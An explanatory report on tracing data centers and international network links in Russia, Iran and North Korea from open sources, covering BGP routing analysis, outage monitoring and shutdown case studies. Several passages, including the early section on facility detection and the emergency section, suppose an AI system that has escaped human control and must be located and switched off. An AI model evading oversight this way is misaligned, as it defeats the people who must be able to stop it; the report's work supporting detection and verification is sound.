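# Mapping data centers and network links in Russia, Iran and North Korea from open sources

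## What outside observers are looking for, and the terms they use

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers together with the electricity supply, cooling and network connections they need. Data centers run websites, banking and government services, and the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Operators in the United States leave a fairly extensive public record of their buildings. Russia, Iran and North Korea publish much less, and outside inspectors cannot visit, so outsiders have to work out from a distance what computing these states have and how it connects to the rest of the world. Network-measurement companies, universities, human rights groups and journalists have done so for years, mostly to track censorship and internet shutdowns. More recently, researchers who study how governments could verify an international agreement on AI have taken an interest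 in the same methods.

### Four questions about a facility

An observer can ask whether a facility exists, where it is, how large it is, and what its computers are doing, which is called its workload. Workloads include training an AI model, running a finished one, and serving websites.

Even when regulatory filings are public and the owner is a well-known company, outside observers can be left with only an informed guess about a data center's workload. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), an entry in the research institute's public catalogue of AI data centers, names the city, Omaha in Nebraska, and the owner of the chips, Google. It uses satellite images and regulatory filings to estimate the electrical capacity of the computing equipment at 237 megawatts. It lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the site's user, but marks this "speculative".

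The first hint that a facility exists tends to come from news, company announcements or purchases of equipment. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources could help to detect an AI system that has escaped human control, a specialist in satellite intelligence explains that commercial images and announcements of chip purchases are enough to follow the construction of very large data centers. Counts of facilities vary because people disagree about what to count. *Russia*, a country profile by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet, lists 105 active data centers. The Russian technology outlet CNews, in *Рынок облачных сервисов в России вырос за год на треть* (2026), reports an industry count of about 200 commercial sites. It credits the largest operator, RTK-TsOD, a subsidiary of state-owned Rostelecom, with 39 data centers and 27,800 rack spaces.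 Two months later, ServerNews' *«Медведково-2», флагманский объект РТК-ЦОД, вошёл в реестр дата-центров Минцифры России* gave the same company 26 facilities with "more than 27,000" racks. The difference probably comes from counting buildings in one case and campuses in the other, rather than from closures.

Location calls for other evidence. Satellite images and permits can fix a building on the map, while sales records often stop at the buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the facilities that housed only 15 percent of them. (The catalogue has grown since. In December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.)

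To estimate a data center's size, observers look at cooling equipment, power connections and whatever the operator or the grid company has disclosed. Here too, the result can depend more on what counts as a data center than on the measurement. Kommersant's *ЦОД в России* (2026), an overview in a Russian business newspaper, gives one consultancy's estimate of about 1.8 gigawatts for all Russian data centers at the start of 2026. Another consultancy had estimated 3.6 gigawatts a year earlier because it included cryptocurrency mining sites.

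The workload is the hardest thing to observe from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require. Remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers need little or none from the suspected state, whereas inspections need its consent. Most of the methods in the first group help show whether a large data center exists. Energy use might also reveal a forbidden training run, but according to the paper, coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Even an inspector inside the building would probably need chips that log their own activity to tell a forbidden run from permitted work. Insiders are therefore the most direct source of evidence about workload available to outside observers, who can't count on one coming forward.

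### Addresses, prefixes and routes

North Korea's public internet is small enough to serve as a worked example. Machines on the internet exchange traffic using numerical addresses. In IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the system, an address has 32 bits, written as four numbers between 0 and 255. A prefix is a block of consecutive addresses that networks treat as one unit. In the prefix 175.45.176.0/24, the "/24" means that the first 24 bits are fixed. The other 8 can vary, which gives 2⁸ = 256 addresses. IPinfo's *AS131279*, a page by a company that sells data on internet addresses, lists four such blocks for North Korea, from 175.45.176.0/24 to 175.45.179.0/24, for a total of 1,024 addresses.

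All four belong to one autonomous system (AS), AS131279. An autonomous system is a network run by a single operator and identified by a number. It exchanges routes with other networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which *The Internet in North Korea* (2015), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, describes as the internet's signalling system. AS131279 announces to its neighbours that they can send it traffic for 175.45.176.0/24. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number at the front, producing a list called the AS path. The Russian carrier TransTelecom, AS20485, became one of these neighbours in October 2017, according to CircleID's *Russia Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017). A network that learned the route from TransTelecom would have seen the path "20485 131279". The rightmost number is the origin, so this path shows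 that the block originates in North Korea and that traffic for it goes through a Russian company. It does not show where the cable runs or which building houses a given machine.

An announced route also doesn't guarantee reachability, which means that traffic sent to an address arrives and gets a reply. Observers test reachability by active probing, in which they send small packets and record the replies. On 8 January 2026, the Iranian authorities cut the country off during mass protests. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, shows that 98.14 percent of Iran's IPv4 address space stayed in the global routing tables while the response to probes dropped to zero. (A later paper puts the remaining response at about 3 percent.) The IPv4 routing tables alone would have suggested an almost normal network, but filters at its edge were discarding the traffic. Madory, an analyst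 at the network-monitoring company Kentik, thinks the authorities kept the routes deliberately so that they could give chosen users access, since withdrawing the routes would have cut everybody off.

Conversely, machines can be running without any public route. Some address ranges, including every address that begins with 10, are reserved for private use, and the public internet does not carry traffic to them. Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped Iran's domestic network in 2012 and found that it used these private addresses. They needed access to servers inside Iran to do this. An internet-wide scan, which probes the whole public address space from outside, misses these machines.

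Commercial databases infer which country an address is in. IPinfo's *North Korea* places 2,312 addresses there, more than twice the number held by the country's only autonomous system, and reports that 1 percent of them answer a probe. The number of internet addresses in North Korea therefore has at least three different values, depending on whether one counts by registration, estimated location or response to a probe.

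### What a data center needs

An AI data center needs chips, power, cooling and network links. Companies use different makes and generations of these specialised processors, so observers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing performance of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the theoretical peak performance of all the AI chips at a site, in 8-bit operations per second, and divides it by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. By this measure, the four types of Google chip in Omaha total about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Using a finished model takes far less hardware than that. A security director in *Signals in the Noise* puts the minimum for running a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen chips, or seventy-two or more for some designs.

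IT power is the electricity that computing equipment draws. A facility's total power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. In a mid-2026 count of 99 sites, Epoch AI put IT power at 15.7 gigawatts and total power at 20.4 gigawatts, a ratio of 1.3. An observer who mistakes the total for IT power would therefore overstate IT power by about 30 percent. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

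The amount of computing a data center gets per megawatt depends on its chips. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 395 megawatts of IT power and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028. That would be two thirds more power but about four and a half times the computing, mostly because newer chips do more per watt. A power estimate for a building in Russia or Iran is therefore weak evidence of its AI capacity unless something is known about the chips. Rack counts, the usual Russian measure, are even weaker evidence, because a rack can hold ordinary web servers or a dense cluster of AI chips. Kommersant's *Центры данных* gives a total of 78,700 racks for the 30 largest commercial operators.

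Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and at modern AI sites the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Network links are easier to hide. A data center that serves the public needs public IP addresses, but one that only trains a model could in principle use just a few, or only private addresses, and would then leave little trace in routing data or scans.

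### Three networks with little in common

North Korea has, in effect, two networks. The public one has a single active autonomous system, and the Internet Society's *North Korea* rates the diversity of its connections abroad as poor. The domestic one, Kwangmyong, has no internet access. *Beyond Pyongyang*, a study by the North Korea specialist publication 38 North, reports that people use Kwangmyong on smartphones, in study centers and for distance learning. It also reports that the network runs over a fiber backbone dating from the early 1990s, and that most citizens have never used the internet. Any computing the state does for its own purposes is more likely to be on the domestic network, which outside probes cannot reach.

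Iran is larger and more connected, but Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, describe just two international gateways. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (AS49666) carries most of the traffic, and a research institute known as IPM (AS6736) mainly serves universities. They write that, according to available reports, the government controls all the major operators in one way or another. Iran also has the National Information Network, a state-run network of domestic websites and services intended to keep working when the global internet does not. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), by Filterwatch, a project that monitors the Iranian internet, reports that in January the authorities switched off this domestic network too, along with mobile phones and even landlines.

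Russia poses a different problem because its internet is so large. The Internet Society counts 5,003 active networks and 32 exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another directly. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it argued that Russia's internet was nearly impossible to isolate because it was so decentralised and had many gateways abroad. That description is now somewhat out of date, because fewer people control what happens on the networks, though there are still many networks. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) finds at least 493 internet providers, but seven of them manage more than half of all Russian internet addresses, and Rostelecom alone has a quarter. Nearly all providers have had to install state filtering equipment. Telecommunications licences of all kinds, including broadcasting, fell from 53,538 in 2016 to 26,229 in 2025.

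### What observers can look up in the United States

Epoch AI's work on Stargate Abilene, a complex in Texas that serves OpenAI, shows how much information is missing elsewhere. The institute had six sources for the site's power capacity, including direct reports and its own models of the cooling equipment and the chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. American operators usually need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit file often lists the number and capacity of the generators, the address and the owner. Builders and grid companies also publish figures, so observers can find errors in one source by checking it against another.

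Outsiders can learn a good deal about Russia's commercial data center market from the trade press, consultancies and companies' advertising. Pepeliaev Group's *The law regulating the operations of data centres has been adopted* (2025), a note by a Russian law firm, explains that the digital ministry must keep a register of data centers from 1 March 2026, but ServerNews adds that registration is voluntary and the contents are not public. Since 2023, providers have also had to report to the state their points of connection with other providers and with exchange points. Isavnin, writing for RIPE Labs, the blog of the European address registry, describes the registries and reporting requirements that the "sovereign internet" law imposed on holders of AS numbers. The Russian state probably already holds much of the data that foreign observers try to reconstruct.

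Observers of Iran have no equivalent of the Texas file. Measurement points inside the country are scarce, and Aceto and colleagues had to base their account of the shutdown largely on reports from outside monitoring projects, with some traffic data that a transit provider supplied in confidence. For North Korea, 38 North uses satellite images, state media and the accounts of people who have escaped. State media show what the state wants to show, and escapees mostly know the places where they lived and worked, so a data center inside a military compound could easily be missing from both sources.

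### Why the place matters in an emergency

A government with good reason to think a dangerous AI system is running in one of these countries needs a named site and a named operator for almost anything it does next. To ask another government to switch off a machine, it needs a more precise location than "somewhere near Tehran", and to impose sanctions, it needs names to list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point about inspections for undeclared clusters of AI chips, where open sources and satellite images could first identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit. Once a facility is known and under control, stopping it is comparatively simple, since the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe.

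Such a request needs both an operator and a building, but a single source tends to supply only one of them. Routing data lead to an operator, who may have dozens of buildings, while a satellite image shows a building whose tenant may be unknown. Matching the operator to the building takes time, and Wasil and colleagues want violations detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage.

A state can act much more directly on data centers in its own territory. *Дата-центры могут передать под временное управление за отказ резервировать мощности* (CNews, 2026) relays a newspaper report that Russia's digital ministry wants commercial operators to hold 10 percent of their capacity in reserve for essential online services. After an attack on a data center that hosts such services, an operator would have to provide a replacement site within a day, and the state could place companies that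 refuse under temporary administration. The proposal would exempt data centers that a company uses only for itself, such as a bank's, but it suggests how quickly Moscow expects to be able to act on a facility when it knows which operator to contact. A foreign government would in most cases have to persuade Moscow to contact the operator, and would need to identify the facility.

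## Routing tables: which networks connect a country to the world

An observer with enough BGP announcements can work out which operators connect a country to the rest of the internet, without visiting the country or asking its government. Archives of these announcements are free, and Fontugne, Shah and Aben (2017) analysed 14 years of them in *The (thin) Bridges of AS Connectivity*.

### From announcements to upstream networks

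The data come mainly from two public services, RouteViews at the University of Oregon and the Routing Information Service (RIS) of RIPE NCC, the European address registry. Both run route collectors, which hold BGP sessions with other operators' routers and record the routes those routers announce. According to *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025), the services publish full snapshots every few hours and logs of changes every few minutes. A router that sends its routes to a collector is called a vantage point. Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues counted 1,526 vantage points at RIS and 1,071 at RouteViews in May 2023 (*Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points*, 2024). About a third of them sent a route for nearly every prefix on the internet.

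A collector's location affects which networks it records. Most RIS collectors sit at internet exchange points and record networks attached to the same exchange, as RIPE NCC's *Route collectors* explains, while "multi-hop" collectors accept sessions from anywhere in the world. RouteViews added eight collectors in 2025. Its peering policy favours networks that are well connected in their region and willing to send all their routes, according to APNIC's *All the new things* (2026).

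The next step is to pick out one country's prefixes from the global IPv4 table, which had 1,058,575 entries on 20 June 2026 (APNIC, *IPv4 Routing Table Report*, 2026). North Korea normally accounts for four. Observers usually start with the registries' delegation files, which list blocks of addresses and AS numbers with a country code. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) used the files for each date they studied, because the lists change.

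Country codes can be misleading because they come from registration paperwork. *Internet Identifiers in time of war* identified 54 AS numbers whose code changed from Ukraine to Russia between February 2022 and November 2023. For 37 of them, the change came while RIPE NCC was revising how it assigned country codes, so counting every change as a network that had gone over to Russia would give too high a total. In *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021), Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues instead looked up each address in a commercial location database, which can also be wrong, and used the registry files only where the database had no answer.

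The observer then reads the AS paths of the selected prefixes. For 175.45.176.0/24, one of North Korea's prefixes, the path seen from abroad ends in "4837 134544 131279". Reading from right to left, the North Korean operator (AS131279) passes the route to Cenbong Holdings (AS134544), which passes it to the Chinese carrier China Unicom (AS4837), which passes it to many international carriers. Only vantage points outside the country are useful here, because a path recorded inside it may never cross the border.

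Two neighbouring networks usually have one of two arrangements. A transit provider sells its customer access to the whole internet, while peers exchange traffic only for their own addresses and those of their customers, usually without payment. The contracts are private, so researchers infer the relationships from the paths. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues then score how much a country depends on each transit network. From a single vantage point, the score of a network N is

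score(N) = Σ (addresses in the prefix ÷ addresses in the country) × (1 ÷ d)

The sum runs over all the country's prefixes whose path crosses N, and d is the number of steps between N and the origin. The final score is a weighted average over the vantage points that excludes outliers and gives less weight to vantage points that share a network.

The North Korean prefix above holds a quarter of the country's 1,024 addresses. It adds 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 to the score of Cenbong Holdings, one step from the origin, and 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 to that of China Unicom, two steps away. The score discounts distance because each further step makes it more likely that other routes exist that the collectors can't see. For North Korea, this discount probably understates China Unicom's importance, since every visible path through Cenbong leads to China Unicom. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues applied the score to 75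 countries. In the median country, the most influential network carried traffic towards 35 percent of the addresses. Where local operators could check the list of the top five networks, it was 90 percent accurate on average.

The last step is to repeat the mapping later and compare the results, which can show whether a link reported as cut is still in use. On 7 March 2022, Converge Digest's *Kentik* (2022) reported that the American carrier Cogent had begun to disconnect its Russian customers, believed to include Rostelecom. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, compared routes to Rostelecom from 32 vantage points on 8 February and 8 March. Cogent appeared directly before Rostelecom over 140 percent more often on the second date. *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (Aben, 2022) also reports no evidence that any of the two companies' major interconnection points had disappeared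 by 17 March, although Cogent had lost eight other Russian neighbours, including TransTelecom.

### Two North Korean cases

North Korea is a good test because its routing is simple enough to check by hand. From late 2010, nearly all of its routes ran through China Unicom. The exception was a satellite link from Intelsat, which CircleID's *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* dates to 2012 and 2013. Routes through TransTelecom appeared at 09:07:51 UTC on 1 October 2017 and were briefly unstable before settling, which left North Korea with two upstream networks. The collectors publish changes every few minutes, so anyone watching could have noticed the new link almost at once.

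The time stamp shows when a route was first announced publicly, which may be much later than when the link was built. After 38 North published *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea*, TransTelecom replied that it had "historically had a connection" to North Korea's network under an agreement signed in 2009. If so, a link may have existed for up to eight years without a public route. But TransTelecom didn't explain when the connection was built or what it carried.

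In the second case, a faulty security record caused the routes to lose most of their reach. BGP does not check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. To make false announcements easier to reject, the holder of a prefix can publish a route origin authorization (ROA), a cryptographically signed record of which AS may originate the prefix. The ROA can also set a maximum prefix length, which limits how small a block the AS may announce. As Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* explains, a router that validates routes compares the rightmost AS number in the path and the prefix length with the ROA. Many large carriers discard routes that fail this check.

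At 09:30:15 UTC on 18 March 2025, APNIC signed North Korea's first ROA. It allowed prefixes no longer than /22, a single block of 1,024 addresses, but North Korea announces its addresses as four /24 blocks, so all four routes became invalid. Madory's *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* traces the effects in RouteViews data. From 09:36 the number of vantage points with a route to 175.45.176.0/24 fell sharply. The Swedish carrier Arelion dropped the route first, which removed it from almost a hundred vantage points, and GTT and Verizon soon followed. For a while many networks reached North Korea through Cogent instead, until Cogent dropped the route too. The count levelled off at around 100 because some carriers, including Telecom Italia Sparkle, kept carrying the route. More than 16 hours after the first ROA, North Korea published additional ROAs and all four routes became valid.

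On a graph of total visibility, this decline would have been hard to tell from an attack or a deliberate shutdown, and North Korea's connection has been attacked before. But it began six minutes after the record was signed, which points to the record as the cause. The order in which carriers dropped the route also fits that explanation, because if the origin had withdrawn the route, it would have disappeared from carriers whether or not they validate. Madory also considered sabotage. In 2024 an attacker had got into the registry account of Orange España, a Spanish operator, and caused an outage by publishing false ROAs. He thought a mistake was more likely, because the misconfiguration he sees most often is a maximum length that is too short. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that more than 91 percent of the invalid results they studied came from harmless routes, which supports his reading.

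The episode also showed how North Korea divides its routes. Every visible path to 175.45.176.0/24 went through China, and every visible path to the neighbouring 175.45.177.0/24 went through Russia. The collector data doesn't show whether one link would take over if the other failed.

Aben's 2015 study for RIPE NCC, *The Internet in North Korea*, found that the country's connections might extend beyond these four prefixes. It discussed addresses in a Chinese block that were registered under the name of North Korea's state telecommunications company. On 20 August 2015, that block and a second Chinese prefix disappeared from the routing tables at roughly the same time as the four official ones. But the Chinese prefixes had stayed up during a North Korean outage ten days earlier, so the evidence for a connection is weak. The study also found that 20 to 35 percent of test queries to North Korea's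 name servers got answers during an outage in which the collectors had no route to them. A few networks may have kept a local route that never reached a collector, although faked replies could also explain the result.

### Iran's gateways

Iran has hundreds of networks, but most of their international traffic has to pass through a few of them. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka selected networks that still seemed reachable during the spring 2026 shutdown and collected all the paths to them in RIS snapshots from five dates that year. They calculated the share of these paths that crossed the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), under either of two AS numbers, or the research institute IPM. The share was 100 percent for the telephone company TCI, the mobile operators MCCI and Irancell, and the hosting company HostIran. It was far lower for some networks that use foreign carriers or only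 appear to be in Iran.

TIC buys transit from foreign carriers, including Rostelecom and Gulf Bridge International, a cable company in the Gulf. Aceto and colleagues report that on 8 January 2026 TIC disconnected from both, as well as from several other transit providers and all its settlement-free peers, yet most Iranian IPv4 prefixes remained in the global tables. An observer therefore has to track the links between networks as well as the number of prefixes.

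Traceroutes provide a partial check on BGP data because they list the routers that test packets actually pass through. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) studied traceroutes between small measurement devices in Central Asia and nearby countries, and found that 80.7 percent of Iran's traceroutes passed through Russia. This figure covers only regional tests, so it is weak evidence about Iran's traffic with Europe or the Gulf.

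The same method works for a single organisation if it has its own AS number. *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (2019) mapped the neighbours of AS50692, which belongs to the Iranian car maker Iran Khodro, and the neighbours of those neighbours. An observer who suspected an Iranian company of running a large data center could find its network providers this way. A company that uses its provider's addresses would not appear separately.

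Even in normal times, about 12 to 20 percent of the Iranian prefixes in the registry files are not announced globally. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found between 1,453 and 1,917 allocated prefixes, depending on the date, so the unannounced ones number in the hundreds. Operators may be holding them in reserve or using them for services that need no foreign connection, but the routing tables don't show which. This is compatible with the finding that 98 percent of Iran's IPv4 space stayed routed in January 2026, because that figure is most likely a share of the space routed before the shutdown, not of all allocated prefixes.

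### Russia's many exits

Russia has no equivalent of TIC. According to the Internet Society, 74 percent of its active networks either belong to an exchange point or buy service from a member. The Internet Society now counts 32 exchanges in Russia, down from 41 a few years ago. The newer list relies on reports from exchanges and their members and includes only exchanges with at least three members, so the lower count does not necessarily mean that nine have closed. The exchanges vary widely in size. The December 2025 list in the Internet Society's *Russian Federation* shows eight members for an exchange in Irkutsk and 53 for one in Moscow with 19 locations. Piter-IX had 630 connected networks in April 2026, according to a Kommersant report relayed by the Russian news site www1.ru (2026).

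Russia's links abroad are just as spread out. Aben mapped the networks that served Russian users in March 2022 and found that Arelion and the American carrier Lumen had the most influence among the large international carriers. Between 1 February and 19 March, Arelion lost 13 Russian neighbours and gained six, while Lumen lost seven and gained two. The overall structure had barely changed, but Aben expected more changes later because transit contracts typically run for a year.

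The London Internet Exchange's disconnection of the Russian operator MegaFon on 11 March 2022 showed how much redundancy Russia's international links had. Aben examined test paths that had crossed MegaFon's port at the exchange the day before. From about 16:00 UTC, only around a quarter of them still used MegaFon. The rest reached their destinations through Vimpelcom, Rostelecom, TransTelecom and RETN, and some moved to exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. Aben found no significant change in whether the destinations could be reached.

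More recent research has concentrated on Russia's links with Ukraine. Chatzivasileiou's 2025 study, *When Routes Speak Politics*, combined operators' own records of where they connect with estimates of how much one country relies on another's networks. The number of Ukrainian networks at Russian exchanges and other interconnection sites fell by about 85 percent, and the decline began before the invasion. Ukraine's dependence on Russian transit fell more gradually, from around 10 percent to 5 percent over six years. *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering* likewise found that networks had begun to disconnect months before the war, and that little changed afterwards until the end of 2023. Neither study maps all of Russia's current foreign links, so Aben's 2022 map is still useful for the general structure, but not for looking up a particular connection today.

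The Russian state has adapted its controls to this structure. A memo by ACF, Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation, describes thousands of centrally managed filtering points at internet providers and on some cross-border links. An outsider can usually tell from the AS path that traffic passed through the Iranian state's gateway, but the path doesn't show where the Russian state can filter traffic.

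### What the collectors miss

The largest gap in the collectors' data, links between peers, also matters most in Russia. A network that learns a route from a peer normally passes it on to its customers but not to its providers or other peers. If two hosting companies in Moscow exchange traffic directly, a collector in Amsterdam will probably never receive a path containing that link. Only the companies' direct and indirect customers would receive one, and few of them send data to a collector. Alfroy and colleagues calculated that 1.3 percent of the world's 74,000 autonomous systems hosted a vantage point. When they simulated a small internet with the same proportion of vantage points, placed at random, the resulting data included about 5 percent of the peering links.

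The simulated network had only 600 members, so the exact percentage may not carry over to the real internet, but real data also shows a large gap. A private data provider that collects routes from about 1,000 routers recorded 192,000 links that were missing from both RouteViews and RIS, and the public services recorded 401,000 that the provider did not. Because of these gaps, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues restrict their score to countries that depend mainly on transit. Russia doesn't fit that condition well, because operators such as MegaFon peer abroad.

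Backup links are also hard to see, because a router announces only the route it currently prefers. An alternative may not appear until the preferred route fails, so outages and disconnections can reveal backup links, as when MegaFon's traffic moved to four other Russian carriers. A backup link that has never been used can be missing from the archives.

A line between two networks on a routing map can stand for one cable or for connections in a dozen cities. BGP doesn't show a link's capacity or how much traffic crosses it. Piter-IX's peak of 5.5 terabits per second is known because the exchange disclosed it. Delay measurements can hint at congestion. After the invasion, delays on Rostelecom's and TransTelecom's networks began to rise and fall with the time of day, which often means congestion, but Aben wasn't sure of the cause. Routing data identified TransTelecom as the company behind a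 link to North Korea, but the cable's path had to be worked out from other evidence.

An AS path can also be forged. In the hijack that Ipregistry analysed, an attacker announced 256 addresses of the German hosting company Hetzner and wrote Hetzner's AS number at the end of the path. The route passed validation because its origin and length matched Hetzner's ROA, although the announcement had never passed through Hetzner's routers. An unfamiliar path that appears briefly is therefore poor evidence of a real connection, while one that many vantage points record for months is much better evidence.

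Public routing tables don't show domestic networks either, so North Korea could attach a large data center to Kwangmyong without changing its four prefixes. They also reveal little about buildings, since one AS number can cover all of an operator's sites. Rostelecom could move a customer's servers from Moscow to Novosibirsk and keep announcing the same addresses. A newly announced prefix may mean that an operator has opened a data center, or that it has bought addresses, split an existing block or changed provider.

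## Outage monitors: what a shutdown shows about a national network

Outage monitors track whether a country's machines still respond and whether its users are still online, which routing tables don't show. They compare the results with normal levels. Journalists and human rights groups mostly use these monitors to document censorship. A shutdown also gives outsiders a rare chance to see how a national network is organised, because they can record which networks fail together, which return first and which never go down.

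### Signals and baselines

IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), a monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, publishes three main signals. For the first, it checks which address blocks appear in the routes that about 500 vantage points send to RouteViews and RIPE RIS. IODA repeats this check every five minutes, according to its paper *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*. The result is normally so stable that IODA treats even a small drop as a possible disruption.

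The second signal comes from active probing. IODA pings about 4.2 million /24 blocks at least once every ten minutes and infers from the replies whether each block is connected. (A ping is a small packet that most devices answer automatically.) The third signal uses the Merit Network Telescope, a large range of addresses with no machines behind them. Infected computers, scanning software and misconfigured programs send packets there anyway, and IODA counts how many different addresses the packets come from each minute. A reply to a ping requires traffic to pass in both directions, while telescope traffic only has to leave the country.

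The choice of baseline for measuring a drop matters in a long outage. An earlier version of IODA's automatic alarm for telescope traffic went off when the signal fell below 25 percent of its median for the previous seven days. Once a total blackout has lasted more than three and a half days, it fills most of that window, so the median falls to the blackout level and the alarm stops, although nothing has recovered. Analysts of shutdowns that last for weeks need a fixed baseline from before the event.

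Cloudflare delivers web pages for many sites and runs 1.1.1.1, a public DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a site's name. Its Radar service counts the requests, data and DNS queries that arrive from each country, often comparing them with the previous week. Kentik estimates how much data flows to a country or a single network by combining NetFlow records, which are routers' summaries of the traffic passing through them. IPinfo pings addresses around the world once a week. In *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*, Heywood and Martins (2026) count the replies from Iranian addresses in each autonomous system, as a percentage of the level before the shutdown. These weekly counts can show which networks failed, but not at what hour.

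These instruments can give very different figures for the same event. After the shutdown of 8 January 2026, IODA put the remaining response at about 3 percent and IPinfo at about 0.5 percent, while Cloudflare recorded traffic the next morning at less than 0.01 percent of earlier peaks. Different units probably explain much of the gap. If only five of the 100 addresses that normally answer in a /24 block still do, a count of addresses falls to 5 percent, but IODA may still class the whole block as connected. A machine can also answer pings without carrying any user traffic.

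### Iran's shutdowns since 2019

During protests over fuel prices in November 2019, Iranians lost nearly all access to the foreign internet for about five days. Madory recalls that the authorities withdrew the routes of some networks and blocked the traffic of others. Routing archives also suggest a mix of methods. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found 85 percent of Iran's allocated IPv4 prefixes still announced on 17 November, after the shutdown had begun, and 54.7 percent on 21 November. IODA, however, describes the withdrawal of routes as the main method. Internet providers went down at noticeably different times, which suggests that many of them carried out the order on their own equipment.

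In September 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody, Iranian authorities shut down mobile networks at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in total. IODA recorded these nightly shutdowns in both its routing and probing data. Fixed lines stayed on, which IODA's team interprets as a way to limit the shutdown's economic, political and social damage.

The shutdown method changed in June 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and by 18 June traffic from Iran had fallen almost to zero, but the routes hardly changed. Analysts called this a "stealth blackout". Anonymous, Niere and colleagues happened to be testing Iranian censorship from a rented server inside the country, as they report in *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*. Shortly before the shutdown, they found that QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, had stopped working for all 9,000 sites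 in their test. They lost contact with the server between 13:10 and 14:00 UTC on 18 June and regained it on 25 June. Cloudflare had recorded a partial recovery from 21 June, so for four days national traffic was rising while at least one hosting network remained unreachable.

At 11:42 UTC on 8 January 2026, TIC, Iran's main gateway operator, began to withdraw its routes for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Belson (2026), in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*, measured the loss in /48 blocks, the usual unit for IPv6. Iranian networks had been announcing more than 48 million of these blocks, and by 11:50 the number had fallen by about 98.5 percent, to about 737,000.

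Estimates of how much the IPv6 withdrawal affected users depend on the measurement. IPv6 normally made up less than 1 percent of the data flowing into Iran in Kentik's records, but about 12 percent of the human-generated traffic that Cloudflare received from the country. Even the higher figure is too small to explain what followed. From 16:30 UTC, traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in half an hour, and by about 18:45 it had effectively stopped. Filterwatch thinks the authorities removed IPv6 to push users onto IPv4, which their filters handle better. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) calls the withdrawal a possible early sign of the shutdown, but probably not its direct cause.

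An earlier sign came from the mobile network IranCell, where the share of web requests using HTTP/3, which runs over QUIC, had been as high as 40 percent but dropped to 5 percent on the evening of 31 December. Anonymous and colleagues suggest that long-running measurements could detect future shutdowns while the authorities are still preparing them. Two cases are weak evidence for a warning system, particularly since QUIC can also stay blocked after a shutdown ends, as it did in 2025.

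The second shutdown of 2026 began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, places the main drop at 07:06 UTC and a further one at 11:47. Cloudflare found no significant change in announced addresses around that time. Traffic began to return on 26 May. Cloudflare measured a peak that day of 40 percent of the year's maximum and found that 91.6 percent of web requests came from Tehran. It also found that announced IPv6 space was still effectively zero. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports that traffic later settled at about 59 percent of its level before the shutdown. She counts 88 days of blackout, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 because the collapse appears on 1 March in their scan data.

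### Did Iran withdraw its routes in 2026?

Some accounts say that Iran withdrew its BGP announcements nationwide in January 2026. Lantern (2026), which makes software for getting around censorship, lists the withdrawal in its database as starting at 18:45 UTC on 8 January. Marco (2026), who runs a relay for the anonymity network Tor, wrote to a mailing list of network engineers on 7 February about an Iranian IPv6 block that had been missing from the routing tables since the start of January. Some of the same network's IPv4 routes had disappeared too.

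The routing data contradict Lantern's account for IPv4. About 98 percent of the routed IPv4 space stayed in the routing tables, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's snapshots from the RIPE collectors vary by only a few percentage points through both shutdowns. Lantern gives the time as 18:45, which is also when Kentik and Cloudflare saw traffic reach zero, so Lantern may have mistaken blocked traffic for missing routes.

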